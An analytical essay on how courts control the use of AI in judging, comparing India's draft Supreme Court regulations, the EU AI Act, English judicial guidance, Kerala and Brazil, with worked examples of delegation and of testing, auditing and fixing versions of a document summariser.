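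Litigants in court have even less freedom. They do not appoint their judge, so they cannot release her from the duty to decide. A legislature could perhaps let them choose a machine instead, as Vos envisages, but the parties cannot create that option by agreement.

### Four questions, and one case from first reading to signature

No court has adopted a complete test for delegation, but the cases suggest four questions that a judge or someone reviewing her work could answer with evidence.

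| Question | Why it matters | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Who framed the issues? | Leaving out an issue can settle a case | The judge's own list, written before she opened the program |
| Who weighed the evidence? | Whoever decides must also hear | Her notes on the documents and witnesses that the result depends on |
| Could she have decided otherwise? | Heavy reliance can turn a recommendation into the decision | The time she had, her freedom to refuse the program, and how often judges depart from it |
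| Can she defend the reasons unaided? | Fluent text can hide a conclusion that nobody has tested | Her explanation of each step with the program closed |

A judge who could not have decided otherwise, or who cannot defend the reasons, has delegated the decision, even if she did everything else carefully. Whether help with framing the issues and weighing the evidence counts as delegation is more a matter of degree, because lawyers have always framed issues for judges and experts have always explained technical evidence to them.

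Suppose a builder sues a homeowner for 18,000 euros, the last instalment on a new roof. The homeowner won't pay because the roof leaks. The file is 400 pages long, and the court has approved a program that summarises and drafts.

The judge reads the claim and the defence and writes down two issues: whether the work was defective, and what the repair will cost. Then she opens the program, which lists a third issue. The contract gave the homeowner 30 days to report defects, and he took 50. She finds the clause, sees that the builder relied on it in a later submission, and adds the issue to her list. The program helped frame the case, but she compared its list with one she had already written and checked the addition against the contract.

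Next, the program tabulates 60 invoices and summarises the reports of two surveyors. Nobody disputes the invoices, so she checks the total and a few entries and relies on the table. The result depends on the surveyors' evidence, so she reads both reports in full and questions both surveyors at the hearing. The summary did not mention that one inspected the roof in dry weather and the other during a storm. She finds the second more convincing.

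That evening she writes six lines saying that the roof was defective, that the late report doesn't matter because the builder's foreman had already seen the leak, and that the repair cost of 11,000 euros comes off the price. Only then does she ask for a draft, so the program is doing the job Milo did. She was free to decide otherwise, since she had time to think and the program would have drafted the opposite result just as quickly. If it had produced a full judgment for the builder before the hearing, and rejecting it had meant writing twelve pages herself by Friday, her freedom to decide otherwise would have been only formal.

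Paragraph 14 of the draft takes 2,000 euros off the homeowner's deduction on the ground that he made the damage worse by leaving the leak uncovered. She hadn't thought of this and finds it persuasive. Accepting a good point from a helper is not delegation, but neither side has argued this one. Mayer Brown note that a French court could annul an award that depended on an AI-generated argument the parties never had a chance to debate. A judge should hold herself to the same standard. Before inviting the parties' comments, this judge goes back to the photographs, sees a tarpaulin over the leak and deletes the paragraph.

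She looks up the two precedents in the draft, closes the program and explains the result to a colleague, from the defect to the 7,000 euros the homeowner still owes. She gets stuck on the 30-day clause, because the draft's sentence about it sounded better than it was. She rereads the clause, rewrites the paragraph in her own words and signs.

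## Which uses courts permit and forbid

The judge in the roof case chose how to use the drafting program, but someone else had already decided that her court could have it. Control over adoption consists mainly of decisions like this. A court that doesn't want to argue about every new product needs general rules about which uses are acceptable, and the Supreme Court of India's draft regulations try to set such rules for every court and tribunal in the country.

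The regulations are not yet in force. The public had until 20 June 2026 to comment, as The Leaflet's *Explained* notes, but as of early December neither the Supreme Court nor any High Court seems to have announced a starting date. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) proposes requiring every High Court to apply the rules within 24 months of the Supreme Court's announcement. Without a deadline, a High Court that disliked the rules could delay them indefinitely.

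### What India's draft permits

Regulation 19 lists eleven groups of uses. Most help run the court, such as checking new filings for defects, drawing up hearing lists, preparing summonses, removing names from judgments before publication and measuring backlogs. Litigants may get chatbots that explain procedure, and tools for people with disabilities. The uses closest to the judge's work are transcription, translation, legal research, checking citations and summarising documents. The Supreme Court has had a program called SUVAS since 2019 that translates between English and 19 Indian languages, while SUPACE, a research assistant it launched in 2021, is still a pilot, according to National Law University, Jodhpur.

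Despite the list's heading, each use on it still needs prior written approval. Unlisted uses can be approved in the same way. The main difference is that the responsible authority must record its reasons for approving an unlisted use. It must give reasons for refusing any use, listed or not.

The draft regulations don't settle whether courts may use AI to draft judgments. Regulation 19 doesn't mention this use and regulation 20 doesn't forbid it, although the definition of a court process includes drafting. Under regulation 26, a committee of judicial officers and court staff must develop and deploy AI tools "to assist in adjudication". An Indian court could therefore start using a program like Learned Hand with one written approval. It is odd to leave this use to a committee, because few uses matter more for control over the decision.

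### What it forbids

Regulation 20 lists the nine prohibitions that the draft calls absolute. Nobody may let AI reach a judicial outcome alone, or adjudicate or pass sentence without a human in the loop. Courts may not use AI to give people risk scores or predict how parties, witnesses or lawyers will behave. They may not use an opaque system where it could materially affect someone's rights or liberty. The other prohibitions concern training on personal data, surveillance, AI-generated evidence that hides its origin, and anything that compromises confidential deliberations or judicial independence.

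The ban on risk scoring is clearer in its purpose than in its wording. The draft defines a risk score as an estimate of someone's future behaviour, but the ban also mentions the credibility of witnesses, which depends on whether they are telling the truth now. A program that rated a witness's honesty from her voice and expression would presumably fall under the ban, but its supplier could argue that it is exempt because it doesn't predict future behaviour. National Law University, Jodhpur, wants the regulations to expressly prohibit any system that infers emotions or evaluates credibility from behaviour.

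The ban also covers some harmless uses. Suppose a registry wants to send extra reminders to defendants who are likely to miss a hearing. It has to estimate who they are, and the definition of risk scoring includes a score for how likely someone is to miss court. The reminders might keep some of these defendants out of jail, but no Chief Justice could make an exception for this use.

### Where the draft pulls in two directions

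The draft's ban on decisions made "solely" by AI depends on an unusually broad definition of algorithmic decision-making, which covers using a program's output "in whole or in part" to inform, recommend or arrive at a decision. The definition was evidently written to include the influence a program can have on a case long before the decision. But regulation 20 forbids only outcomes that a court reaches through algorithmic decision-making "alone", so it still allows most of that influence.

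The next prohibition closes part of this gap by requiring judges to evaluate independently anything AI produces on an adjudicative question. But it also forbids AI to "perform the function of adjudication" without a human in the loop, which implies that AI may adjudicate with one, whereas regulation 4 allows AI only to assist. The conflict could matter for the AI divorce courts that Justice Bagchi has proposed. They would breach regulation 4, but on a literal reading they might satisfy regulation 20 if a judge reviewed each divorce. Regulation 4 would probably prevail because it states the principle behind the whole draft, but stating outright that no AI system may adjudicate would remove the doubt.

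The rules on opaque systems cause more trouble. Regulation 7 merely restricts them in high-risk applications that affect someone's liberty or rights, while regulation 20 bans them where the effect could be material. A system counts as explainable only if it can describe its reasoning, factors and weightings in terms a person without technical knowledge can understand. A language model's explanation of its own reasoning may be unreliable, and programs that transcribe or translate usually give none. Yet a wrong translation or a missed precedent can affect someone's rights. Read literally, regulation 20 therefore bans several of the uses that regulation 19 permits, and nobody has the power to relax it.

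Courts would surely read the ban more loosely. A committee could decide, for example, that a research program is explainable if it links every statement to a judgment. The absolute rule would then depend on how broadly the committee interpreted "explainable". National Law University, Jodhpur suggests two standards instead. Systems that directly affect outcomes or liberty would have to be fully explainable, while for lower-risk tools a court could accept documentation of the training data and evidence that they work reliably. This division is sensible, but the university puts all automated translation in the lower-risk group, and the translation of witness testimony doesn't belong there.

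Regulations 16 and 17 of the draft favour the adoption of AI. Every court must look for AI that demonstrably reduces delay, improves access to justice or makes administration more efficient. The draft sets a presumption in favour of responsible adoption "unless proved otherwise", and any restriction must be reasonable and no broader than the concern behind it. Regulation 17, headed "Innovation over Restraint", favours adoption when other things are equal.

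None of this strictly contradicts the prohibitions, because a court can be eager to adopt AI in general and still refuse to use it for bail scores. The presumption matters for everything the prohibitions don't cover. An official who suspects that a summarising program drops important documents, but can't yet prove it, is under pressure to approve the program or to write down a concern precise enough to justify a restriction. That is hard to reconcile with the July judgment, in which the judges wanted control to stay "two steps ahead" of the technology. The word "demonstrably" reduces the conflict a little, since it seems to require evidence of a benefit before a court seeks out the tool. A presumption limited to administrative tools would fit the judgment better.

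### How absolute the prohibitions are

Lawyers usually reserve the word "non-derogable" for rights such as freedom from torture, which a state may not suspend even in an emergency. The draft's prohibitions come close to this for court officials. Regulation 56 lets a Chief Justice relax the rules but expressly excludes the prohibitions, and regulation 20 states twice that no authority may relax them.

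Regulation 56 still applies to all the other provisions, however, including the definitions on which the prohibitions depend. A Chief Justice could not permit risk scoring directly, but he could try to change its definition for one bail program so that the program's output no longer counted as a score. He would still have to respect the draft's general principles, but they don't mention risk scoring. Judges would probably reject the change as an evasion, and adding the definitions to the exclusion in regulation 56 would rule it out.

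Legislation is a more serious limit. Under regulation 54, any other law prevails where it conflicts with the regulations, so Parliament could override the ban by authorising a bail-scoring program. The Supreme Court's AI committee must also review the regulations from time to time, and nothing exempts the prohibitions from that review. This is normal for rules that courts make for themselves, but it means an "absolute" ban binds judges and officials only until somebody with more authority changes it.

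### Objections from lawyers and academics

The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association represents the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the association submitted recommendations, raised concerns about the draft and urged caution in deploying AI. This call for caution conflicts with regulation 17's preference for innovation over restraint.

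National Law University, Jodhpur makes 27 main recommendations, several of which would change which uses courts permit. It proposes separate lists of permitted uses for civil and criminal cases, so that a court could use online dispute resolution for a very small civil claim but never for a criminal charge. It would also require any order that relies on AI to show that a human independently applied the law to the facts. That would do more to prevent rubber-stamping than the word "solely" does, although a program can write a paragraph that appears to show independent thought.

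Its most forward-looking objection concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions instead of producing text for someone to read. Regulation 23 mentions autonomous agents, but the draft does not define them or set special limits on them. An agent might check a filing, put the case on a list, summarise the papers and prepare an order. Three of these steps are permitted uses, and a court could approve the fourth. The university recommends requiring a person to authorise any action that changes a court record. This would stop a wrong entry in the register, but it would not stop the agent from passing a misleading summary from one step to the next.

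### Sorting tools by purpose in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its supplier intends it to assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to the facts of a case. Courts may use such systems, but the systems must meet requirements that include accuracy and human oversight. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

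*Recital 61*, part of the Act's introductory text, excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Its examples include communication between staff and removing names from judgments. It also states that the final decision must remain human, but a recital explains a law and doesn't create a duty by itself.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) apply this distinction to specific tools. A program that drafts judgments is high-risk, even if it handles only small claims or undisputed debts. A program that selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case is also high-risk. Ordinary keyword search and software that assigns cases to judges by specialisation and workload are not. A system that sorts incoming claims into categories such as contract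 and inheritance is exempt because the task is narrow and preparatory. It loses the exemption if it also recommends whether the court should admit the claim, even when staff review the recommendation.

Under the Indian draft, a forbidden use can become permitted if a human is added to the loop. In the Commission's view, by contrast, a supplier can't make a high-risk system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement, because a reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose. The Commission's approach is safer, since a court can easily add a reviewer in name only. The Commission also treats linked components as a single system if together they influence a decision, so an agent could be high-risk even if each of its steps is harmless alone.

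One exemption allows a program to compare a judge's finished draft with the file and point out factual questions she has not addressed, provided that it doesn't suggest the answers. This encourages a good habit, because the program is used after somebody has already formed a view, as with Dario Milo in the South African arbitration.

The line is less convincing for chronologies. The Commission places a program that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence outside the high-risk category, reasoning that it organises the material without evaluating it. But making a timeline requires deciding which of 900 pages record an event worth including. A chronology could leave out the letter about the defect as easily as a summary could, and a judge might trust it more because a list of dates looks neutral.

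### Approved tools in England and Kerala

England and Wales rely more on approving tools than on listing uses. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) mainly concerns control over use. It sets out for individual judges the main risks, ways to reduce them and examples of possible uses. A year later, the Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which mainly concerns control over adoption and is for the senior judges and officials who choose the tools.

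Sir Colin Birss, the judge who had ChatGPT summarise an area of law for him, issued the statement in October 2026 as lead judge for AI. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. This resembles the limit that Chief Justice Surya Kant set in Moscow, but "displace" is a softer word. A program that pointed out contradictions between two witnesses would be evaluating evidence, which the Chief Justice ruled out, but it would not necessarily displace the judge's assessment.

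Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the United Kingdom and have no access to the web. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the pilots have covered summaries, transcripts, redaction, accessible language, chronologies, document analysis and administrative work. Legal research and the drafting of judgments are not on that list. The judiciary can extend the list as tools improve, without reinterpreting an absolute rule. But a litigant can't tell from the general principles which uses the judiciary will approve next year.

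The Kerala High Court adopted a simpler policy in July 2025 for the district courts it supervises. According to a summary by National Law University, Jodhpur, which describes the policy as the first in India, AI may assist with administrative and research tasks but may not make final decisions, and judges must always review its work. The policy has no obvious place for a program that drafts judgments, because writing a court's reasons is neither administration nor research.

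If the draft national regulations come into force in Kerala, its High Court could probably keep this stricter approach, because they let each High Court's AI committee issue additional directions to suit local needs. But the committee would have to record its reasons and keep the restriction reasonable, whereas the High Court can now impose it without having to justify it.

### Looking at the steps of a case

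Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath propose a way to identify which parts of a court's workflow can use high-performing AI "without offending due process", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026). Due process is the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, including notice of a case and a chance to be heard before a neutral decision-maker. The proposal covers every agentic workflow that calls a language model, so a supplier could not avoid it by splitting the work among several programs.

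Examining each step can lead to different results from sorting tasks into administrative and adjudicatory ones. India's draft counts issuing a summons as administrative, and the European Commission treats finding a delivery address as ancillary. But if a program picks a tenant's old address in an eviction case, she may never hear of the case and could lose her home without a hearing. Notice is one of the first things due process protects, so this clerical step needs a reliable check.

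Later in the same case, a program summarises the law on late rent for the judge. This is much closer to adjudication, but if the judge shows both sides the summary before the hearing, the tenant's lawyer can point out a mistake in it. At each step, it is useful to ask whether the person affected could find an error and answer it before it made her lose the case. Asking this throughout a procedure would still be a good way for a court to test its list, although it takes longer than consulting the list and assumes that litigants have the time and help to respond.

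### Three uses under three sets of rules

The table compares how each set of rules treats the same tools. Two of the columns describe future law, because India's draft and the EU's high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The entries on ranking are partly inference, because neither the Commission's examples for courts nor the English pilots include ranking.

| Use | India's draft | European Union | England and Wales |
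|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing testimony | Permitted with approval; an officer must certify the transcript | Not high-risk if the tool only transcribes | Approved tools only; the judge must verify the output |
| Ranking urgent cases | Permitted with approval, unless the tool predicts what a person will do | Probably not high-risk if it sorts by date or type of case; probably high-risk if it predicts violence | Approved tools only; the judge must approve any ranking used in judicial work |
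| Scoring bail risk | Forbidden, with no waiver | Usually high-risk; banned if the prediction of an offence rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Approved tools only; the score may not decide bail or displace the judge's discretion |

Transcription is the least controversial of the three uses, but the rules on it differ more than one might expect. The European Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights, but it still places transcription tools outside the high-risk category because their purpose is only to record. Yet a tool that drops the word "not" from a witness's answer can harm the defendant whatever its purpose. India's rule works better here because it requires an officer to certify the text, regardless of what the supplier intended. European courts can impose the same check under their own procedures.

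Whether a court may use a program to rank urgent cases depends largely on what the program has to predict. All three systems could allow software that moves an application up the list because the eviction is on Friday. But to put the most dangerous domestic violence cases first, a program would have to estimate which of the accused are likely to attack again, and India's draft forbids that absolutely. AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* lists domestic violence risk assessment among the high-risk uses, so EU law regulates it but does not ban it. An Indian registry would have to rank such cases by date or by what the applicants wrote, and the woman in the greatest danger might wait longest. A program could also underestimate the danger to her, so a court that used one would still need somebody to read the applications it put last.

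On bail, the EU's ban is much narrower than India's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if a system predicts a criminal offence solely from profiling or someone's personality. A person asking for bail has usually been charged, and a score that considers verifiable facts about the alleged crime does not rest solely on a profile. The word "solely" leaves as large a gap here as in India's rule on AI judgments. The European Commission does treat tools that criminal courts use to predict reoffending as high-risk, with no exemption possible. The EU's approach still leaves room for a tool like the bail algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, though any benefit would depend on judges not following bad scores.

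India's draft ban is stricter for judges than the EU's rules but may be easier to avoid, because it forbids risk scoring only "in Court processes", whereas the EU's category also covers scores made for the police, probation officers and prisons. National Law University, Jodhpur wants the regulations to cover predictive risk reports that state prosecution agencies submit. Under the draft, an Indian judge may not use a program to predict whether a defendant will flee, but she might still find a prediction from a police program in the papers opposing bail.

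## Approving, testing and monitoring the tools

India's draft permits a High Court to use AI to summarise documents, but a particular program may summarise them badly. Somebody has to test the program before judges rely on it, keep checking it afterwards and be able to switch it off. The Supreme Court of India proposes three kinds of body for this work. A full-time Apex Body of judges, officials and outside experts would set national minimum standards. Each High Court would have an AI Committee made up mainly of judges, and an AI Secretariat under an officer of district judge rank would do the daily work. The committee would make most of the decisions about its own court's tools.

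### One summariser, from offer to suspension

Suppose a company offers a High Court a program that summarises appeal files of several hundred pages in five. The committee has to approve both the company and the program, and it reviews an evaluation of the company's technical ability, legal compliance, ethical standards, data security and finances. The Secretariat can approve some tools by itself within 30 days, but only administrative ones that resemble an approved tool and use no personal data about the parties. This program doesn't qualify, because it handles personal data and influences what judges know about a case.

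Before it approves the program, the committee must receive a technical and ethical impact assessment. The assessment describes the program's purpose, design, training data and security, and the risks of bias, error, hallucination and misuse. It also covers how the program explains its output, how a human stays involved and what happens if someone is harmed. The draft doesn't specify who writes the assessment. If the company selling the program does, it will supply the committee's main evidence. The draft also doesn't require a measured error rate, so whoever writes the assessment could describe the risk of hallucination and promise care without measuring how often the program hallucinates.

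A time-limited test would supply the missing number. The Secretariat can supervise one on a separate system, where nobody may use the output in a real case, and the committee sees the results before it decides. Under regulation 36, the committee may order a test "in suitable cases" but doesn't have to, and the regulation sets no pass mark. DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* (2026) nevertheless lists the test among the steps before full deployment, as if it were routine. For a summariser, the test ought to be compulsory, because nobody can find an omission by reading only the summary. The Secretariat could take 200 closed appeals, ask judges to list the documents that mattered in each, and count how many of the tool's summaries leave out at least one. It could have clerks summarise the same files for comparison.

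The committee then decides whether to approve the program. It consists of at least three judges and a senior member of the Secretariat, who may also be a judge, so it could decide without an engineer present. Its approval covers only the stated purpose. If judges later want summaries of bail applications, the committee has to approve that use separately and record its reasons.

The court enters the program in its AI register, with the supplier's name, the approved purpose, any conditions, and records of assessments, audits and incidents. The draft doesn't require a version number, so the register could show that the committee approved the summariser in March but not whether judges were still using the same version in October.

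A designated officer, who may be a judge or a member of the court's staff, supervises the program and takes responsibility for its use. She sees the summaries and can reject any of them. She has no express right to be told what the company has changed.

The court must audit the program on technical, legal and ethical grounds at least once a year, and the findings determine whether it keeps the program. The audit must be "in-house", and nobody may give the source code, algorithms or datasets to an outside party for an audit elsewhere. This protects litigants' files and the supplier's secrets, but the Secretariat would be auditing programs it had helped to test and supervise.

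American rule-makers have considered a stricter standard for AI evidence that litigants bring to court. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes a draft note under which judges would ask whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, what records it keeps, and whether someone else could reproduce the output. A court shouldn't trust its own software on weaker evidence than it would demand from a litigant. India could let outside experts work on court premises to keep the files secure, although the word "in-house" may rule this out.

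Seven months after approval, a summary leaves out the receipt that proves an appeal arrived on time. The judge is about to dismiss the appeal as late when the appellant's lawyer produces the receipt. Nobody has lost a case, but the draft also counts a substantial risk of harm as an incident, so the officer must report it to the Secretariat immediately. The Secretariat records it, starts remedial measures, informs the committee, and shares the lessons with the other High Courts and the Apex Body. Sharing the lessons is one of the draft's best features, because several courts may be using the same program. But the process works only if somebody notices the error, and here the judge missed it until the lawyer produced the receipt.

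The rules on suspension are less clear. Regulation 21 lets the committee suspend a program that someone has used in a prohibited way. For an ordinary error, the draft provides only for "remedial measures", which presumably include suspension. It doesn't say how serious an error must be to justify suspension, or whether the Secretariat can suspend the program on its own while it waits for the committee, which may meet only every three months. A sensible committee would settle both points when it approved the program.

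Once the program is out of use, the Secretariat activates a fallback plan and notifies the committee within 24 hours. Every High Court must have such a plan and test it periodically. Here the fallback is for clerks to write the summaries, or for judges to read the files without them. A court that had cut its clerks because the summariser worked well could have nobody to carry out even a good plan.

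Kerala has another kind of fallback. Its High Court told lower courts to record witness testimony with the program Adalat.AI from 1 November 2025, according to Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025). If the program fails, judges may use only alternative platforms that the High Court's IT Directorate has vetted. This keeps sensitive recordings away from unknown companies, but a second platform is little help if the internet connection has failed. Under the draft, Kerala could keep using Adalat.AI while its Secretariat reviewed the program, which could take up to a year.

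### How an update undoes an approval

The company can change the summariser after the committee approves it. Such a program often combines the company's own software, instructions that users never see, and a language model that another company may run on its own servers. A change to any of these can change the summaries. The court's contract binds the company that signed it, which may have little influence over the model's developer.

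Suppose the approved version left out an important document in four of the 200 test files, or 2%. The court produces 1,000 summaries a month, so about 20 are defective, and the committee decided that careful judges could cope with this. A month after the annual audit, the supplier switches to a cheaper model that leaves out an important document 8% of the time, which raises the number of defective summaries to 80 a month. If nobody notices before the next audit, 11 months later, judges will have received about 660 more defective summaries than the committee expected.

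The assessment, the test results and the register entry all still look valid, but they describe a program that the court no longer has. A drop of that size is plausible, since GPT-4.1 did much worse than the older GPT-4o in the American accident experiment.

A small spot check could easily miss the change. If 8% of summaries are defective, a random sample of 20 has about a 19% chance (0.92^20) of containing no defective ones. Running the original 200 files again would be far more reliable, because the court would expect about 16 omissions instead of four. The court should keep those files secret from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the program to pass.

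### What control over the tool requires

The most important protection is a fixed version. The contract should forbid the supplier to change the model, the hidden instructions or the settings until the court has tested the replacement. The supplier therefore has to announce updates in advance and keep the old version running during testing. India's draft requires neither, although its vague duty of "disclosure" might cover some updates. A committee could make a fixed version a condition of its approval without waiting for an amendment.

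The court also needs logs that record each file the program received, the summary it produced, the version and the time. When the missing receipt comes to light, the Secretariat can use the logs to find every other appeal that the same version summarised. But the logs also show which passages a judge asked about, and a court administrator might guess from these how she was going to decide. An auditor usually needs only the file and the summary, so the court could keep the judge's questions sealed unless an appeal or a complaint made them relevant.

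The draft is strong on inspection and data. It requires contracts to let the Secretariat inspect the program and its underlying data, and programs that process sensitive judicial data must run on court premises or a sovereign cloud, which generally means servers under national control. The draft is weaker on how to leave a supplier. The court can terminate the contract after a breach, and it keeps ownership of a tool developed with its data, or at least a permanent free licence to use it. But the court may also want to leave because the price has doubled or a competitor is better. To do so, it needs a right to end the contract without proving fault, its records in a format other programs can read, and a few months of continued service while it moves.

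How easily a court can get these things depends on what it buys or builds. It can pay for a commercial model that runs on the supplier's servers, run an open-weight model on its own servers, or have its own staff build the tool. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the numerical values that make it work. Few courts could afford to train a large language model from scratch, so building in-house usually means writing software around an existing model or training a small one for a narrow task.

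| What the court needs | Commercial model on the supplier's servers | Open-weight model on court servers | Tool built in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed version | Only if the contract guarantees it, and perhaps only until the supplier retires the model | Yes, as long as the court keeps its copy | Yes, if the underlying model also runs on court servers |
| Logs and data under its control | Depends on the contract | Yes | Yes, unless the tool sends text to an outside model |
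| The right to inspect and test | Can test the output, but can rarely examine the model | Can test and examine the model, but may not know its training data | Can also read and change its own software |
| A way out | Needs a notice period and usable records | Can continue without the developer | Depends on keeping the engineers who built it |
| What it must provide itself | Skilled buyers and testers | Servers, security and technical staff | All of these and a development team |

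An open-weight model on court servers seems the best choice for appeal files if it passes the test, because the court can keep an identical copy for years. Several High Courts could share the servers and engineers. A commercial model makes more sense for translating published judgments, because the text is already public and readers can report mistakes. A court has the most control over software it builds itself, but a program that only two people understand can be as hard to replace as a supplier's.

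One clause in the draft might take this choice away from the courts, because it requires suppliers to provide "complete technical documentation" of a system's architecture and training data. Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish that much, and many developers of open-weight models don't disclose all their training data either. High Courts would have few capable models left if they enforced the clause strictly, and would be breaking the rules from the start if they ignored it. The American draft note offers a way round a similar problem. Judges would generally reject the output of a process that nobody can explain, but a party could overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate. The committee would learn more about a summariser from a good test on 200 files than from a description of its training data.

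### Brazil's council and America's many courts

India's draft leaves most approvals to the High Courts, whereas Brazil has given more of the work to one national body. The National Council of Justice (CNJ, its Portuguese initials) supervises nearly all of the country's courts. CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) sets rules for how courts develop, use and govern AI, replacing the more general approach of a 2020 resolution. A National AI Committee oversees the system. CNJ also runs Sinapses, a shared platform on which courts can store, test, train, distribute and audit models. A court can offer a useful tool to others so they don't have to build their own.

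Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, credit Brazil's rapid adoption to strong central governance and a common commitment to digital records. They describe Brazilian courts building their own generative AI systems under rules that ban some uses and require safeguards for risky ones. The United States has no comparable authority over all its courts, and they find fewer court-specific systems there and more local pilots and experiments. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who served on the CNJ working group on generative AI, so she knows the system well but isn't a detached observer.

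Central governance makes better use of scarce engineers. If every American court has to negotiate its own contract, small courts will probably accept whatever terms the supplier offers. But a defective summariser on a shared platform could affect courts all over the country. Local pilots limit the damage and let courts compare products, provided that they publish their results. India's draft combines national minimum standards with local approval. Its sharing of incident reports also gives the High Courts some of the benefits of a central system.

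Brazil's control also has a large gap. Itabira Online, a local news site, reports that courts may build or buy tools, and that judges should preferably use those their court provides and monitors. If a court offers none, its judges may contract with chatbot suppliers themselves, provided they respect the CNJ's risk criteria. A judge with a personal subscription can't insist on a fixed version or inspect the supplier's servers, and the court may have no logs. The exception is understandable, since judges without an official tool might use a chatbot anyway, but it means that central control is weakest in the courts with the fewest resources.

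Even a central body has to find out which AI projects its courts are running. CNJ's *Ata N. 2395889* (2025) records that in November 2025, eight months after the resolution, the National AI Committee sent state, federal and labour courts a circular about mapping their AI projects. This may have been a routine update of an earlier survey, but rules and a platform evidently weren't enough to keep the list current.

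### Two steps ahead, or several years behind

The Supreme Court of India looked to enforceable regulations to keep control "two steps ahead" of AI, but its own regulations were still in draft six months after publication.

The American federal courts have been much slower. Their rule-makers spent three years studying evidence produced by AI, such as a program's finding that two works of art are similar. Proposed Rule 707 would require such output to meet the same standards as an expert's opinion when a party presents it without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a version in August 2025, revised it after mixed comments, and decided on 7 May 2026 not to send the revision forward yet. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), published a week later, no version could take effect for more than three years, which would be six years after the study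 began.

Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* that the committee then planned a symposium of litigators and technology experts. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The article lists concerns about burdens on litigators, the slowness of policymaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

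Some of this delay was deliberate. In a survey, only 15 judges said they had dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images, and a few commentators thought that Rule 707 would address a problem that didn't exist. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Waiting can be wise when nobody knows what the problem will look like, but Furman concedes that "the rule-making process is slow". The committee therefore drafted a deepfake rule to keep in reserve in case judges need it. That is about as much as a formal rule-maker can do to prepare in advance, although the reserve text would still have to go through the approval process.

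Formal rulemaking can be faster elsewhere. In early November 2026, Ontario's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of its rules on AI evidence and deepfakes that month, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026). In Brazil, the text put to a vote dates the CNJ's working group on generative AI to 30 November 2023 and the vote to 18 February 2025, less than 15 months later (CNJ, 2025). That is still longer than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

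The usual reply is that formal rules need only set the principles, and that a standing body with delegated powers can deal with each new product. India's Apex Body could revise the minimum standards and issue guidelines without amending the regulations. A separate AI Content Verification Authority would update the standards for checking AI-generated material, a subject close to the one that has delayed the Americans. Similarly, in a revised draft of Brazil's resolution, CNJ (2025) allowed courts to obtain data from private sources that met security and audit requirements, which the National AI Committee could set.

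This reply is largely convincing, but a standing body needs the power to decide as well as to study. On 24 November, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member standing committee on AI. The committee will evaluate risks, develop safeguards and send the court regular reports and recommendations, but the announcement doesn't mention a power to approve or suspend tools. One member works for Spellbook, a company that sells AI software to lawyers. Members from AI companies bring knowledge that judges lack, but they would need to stand aside when their employer's products came up.

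Delegation also reduces public scrutiny. The Indian public had only 17 days to comment on the draft regulations, and the draft doesn't require the Apex Body to consult anyone before it changes the minimum standards. The Apex Body could still act quickly and openly by publishing each change with reasons and inviting comments afterwards.

A court should be able to keep its own tools on a fixed version until it approves an update, because no committee can keep up with a supplier that changes its model overnight. With fixed versions, a committee that meets every three months is fast enough for most updates. Security flaws are an exception, since leaving one open for three months could expose litigants' files. The Secretariat could install an urgent repair at once, rerun the 200 test files the same day, and ask the committee to confirm the change at its next meeting. A court can't control updates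 to the programs that litigants and their lawyers use, so it will usually learn about a new kind of fake evidence only when someone brings it to court.

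## Whether people catch AI errors

A program that passed its tests and hasn't changed since will still make some mistakes, and courts rely on people to find them. Regulation 8(3) of the Supreme Court of India's draft treats every AI output as advisory and requires "reasonable care" to verify it before anyone uses it. But the responsible officer may waive verification by recording reasons in writing, and staff don't have to check individual outputs of an administrative tool that the AI Secretariat has certified as reliable.

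The exception for administrative tools is sensible if the certificate is based on real tests, because nobody will carefully check 400 hearing notices a day. The other exception is harder to defend because it isn't limited to administrative work and the draft doesn't specify which reasons are good enough. A judge with 60 cases on her list could write that she had no time to check. She would still be responsible for the result, and an order that relied on an invented precedent would still be void under the July judgment, but the exception does nothing for the litigant if the output is wrong.

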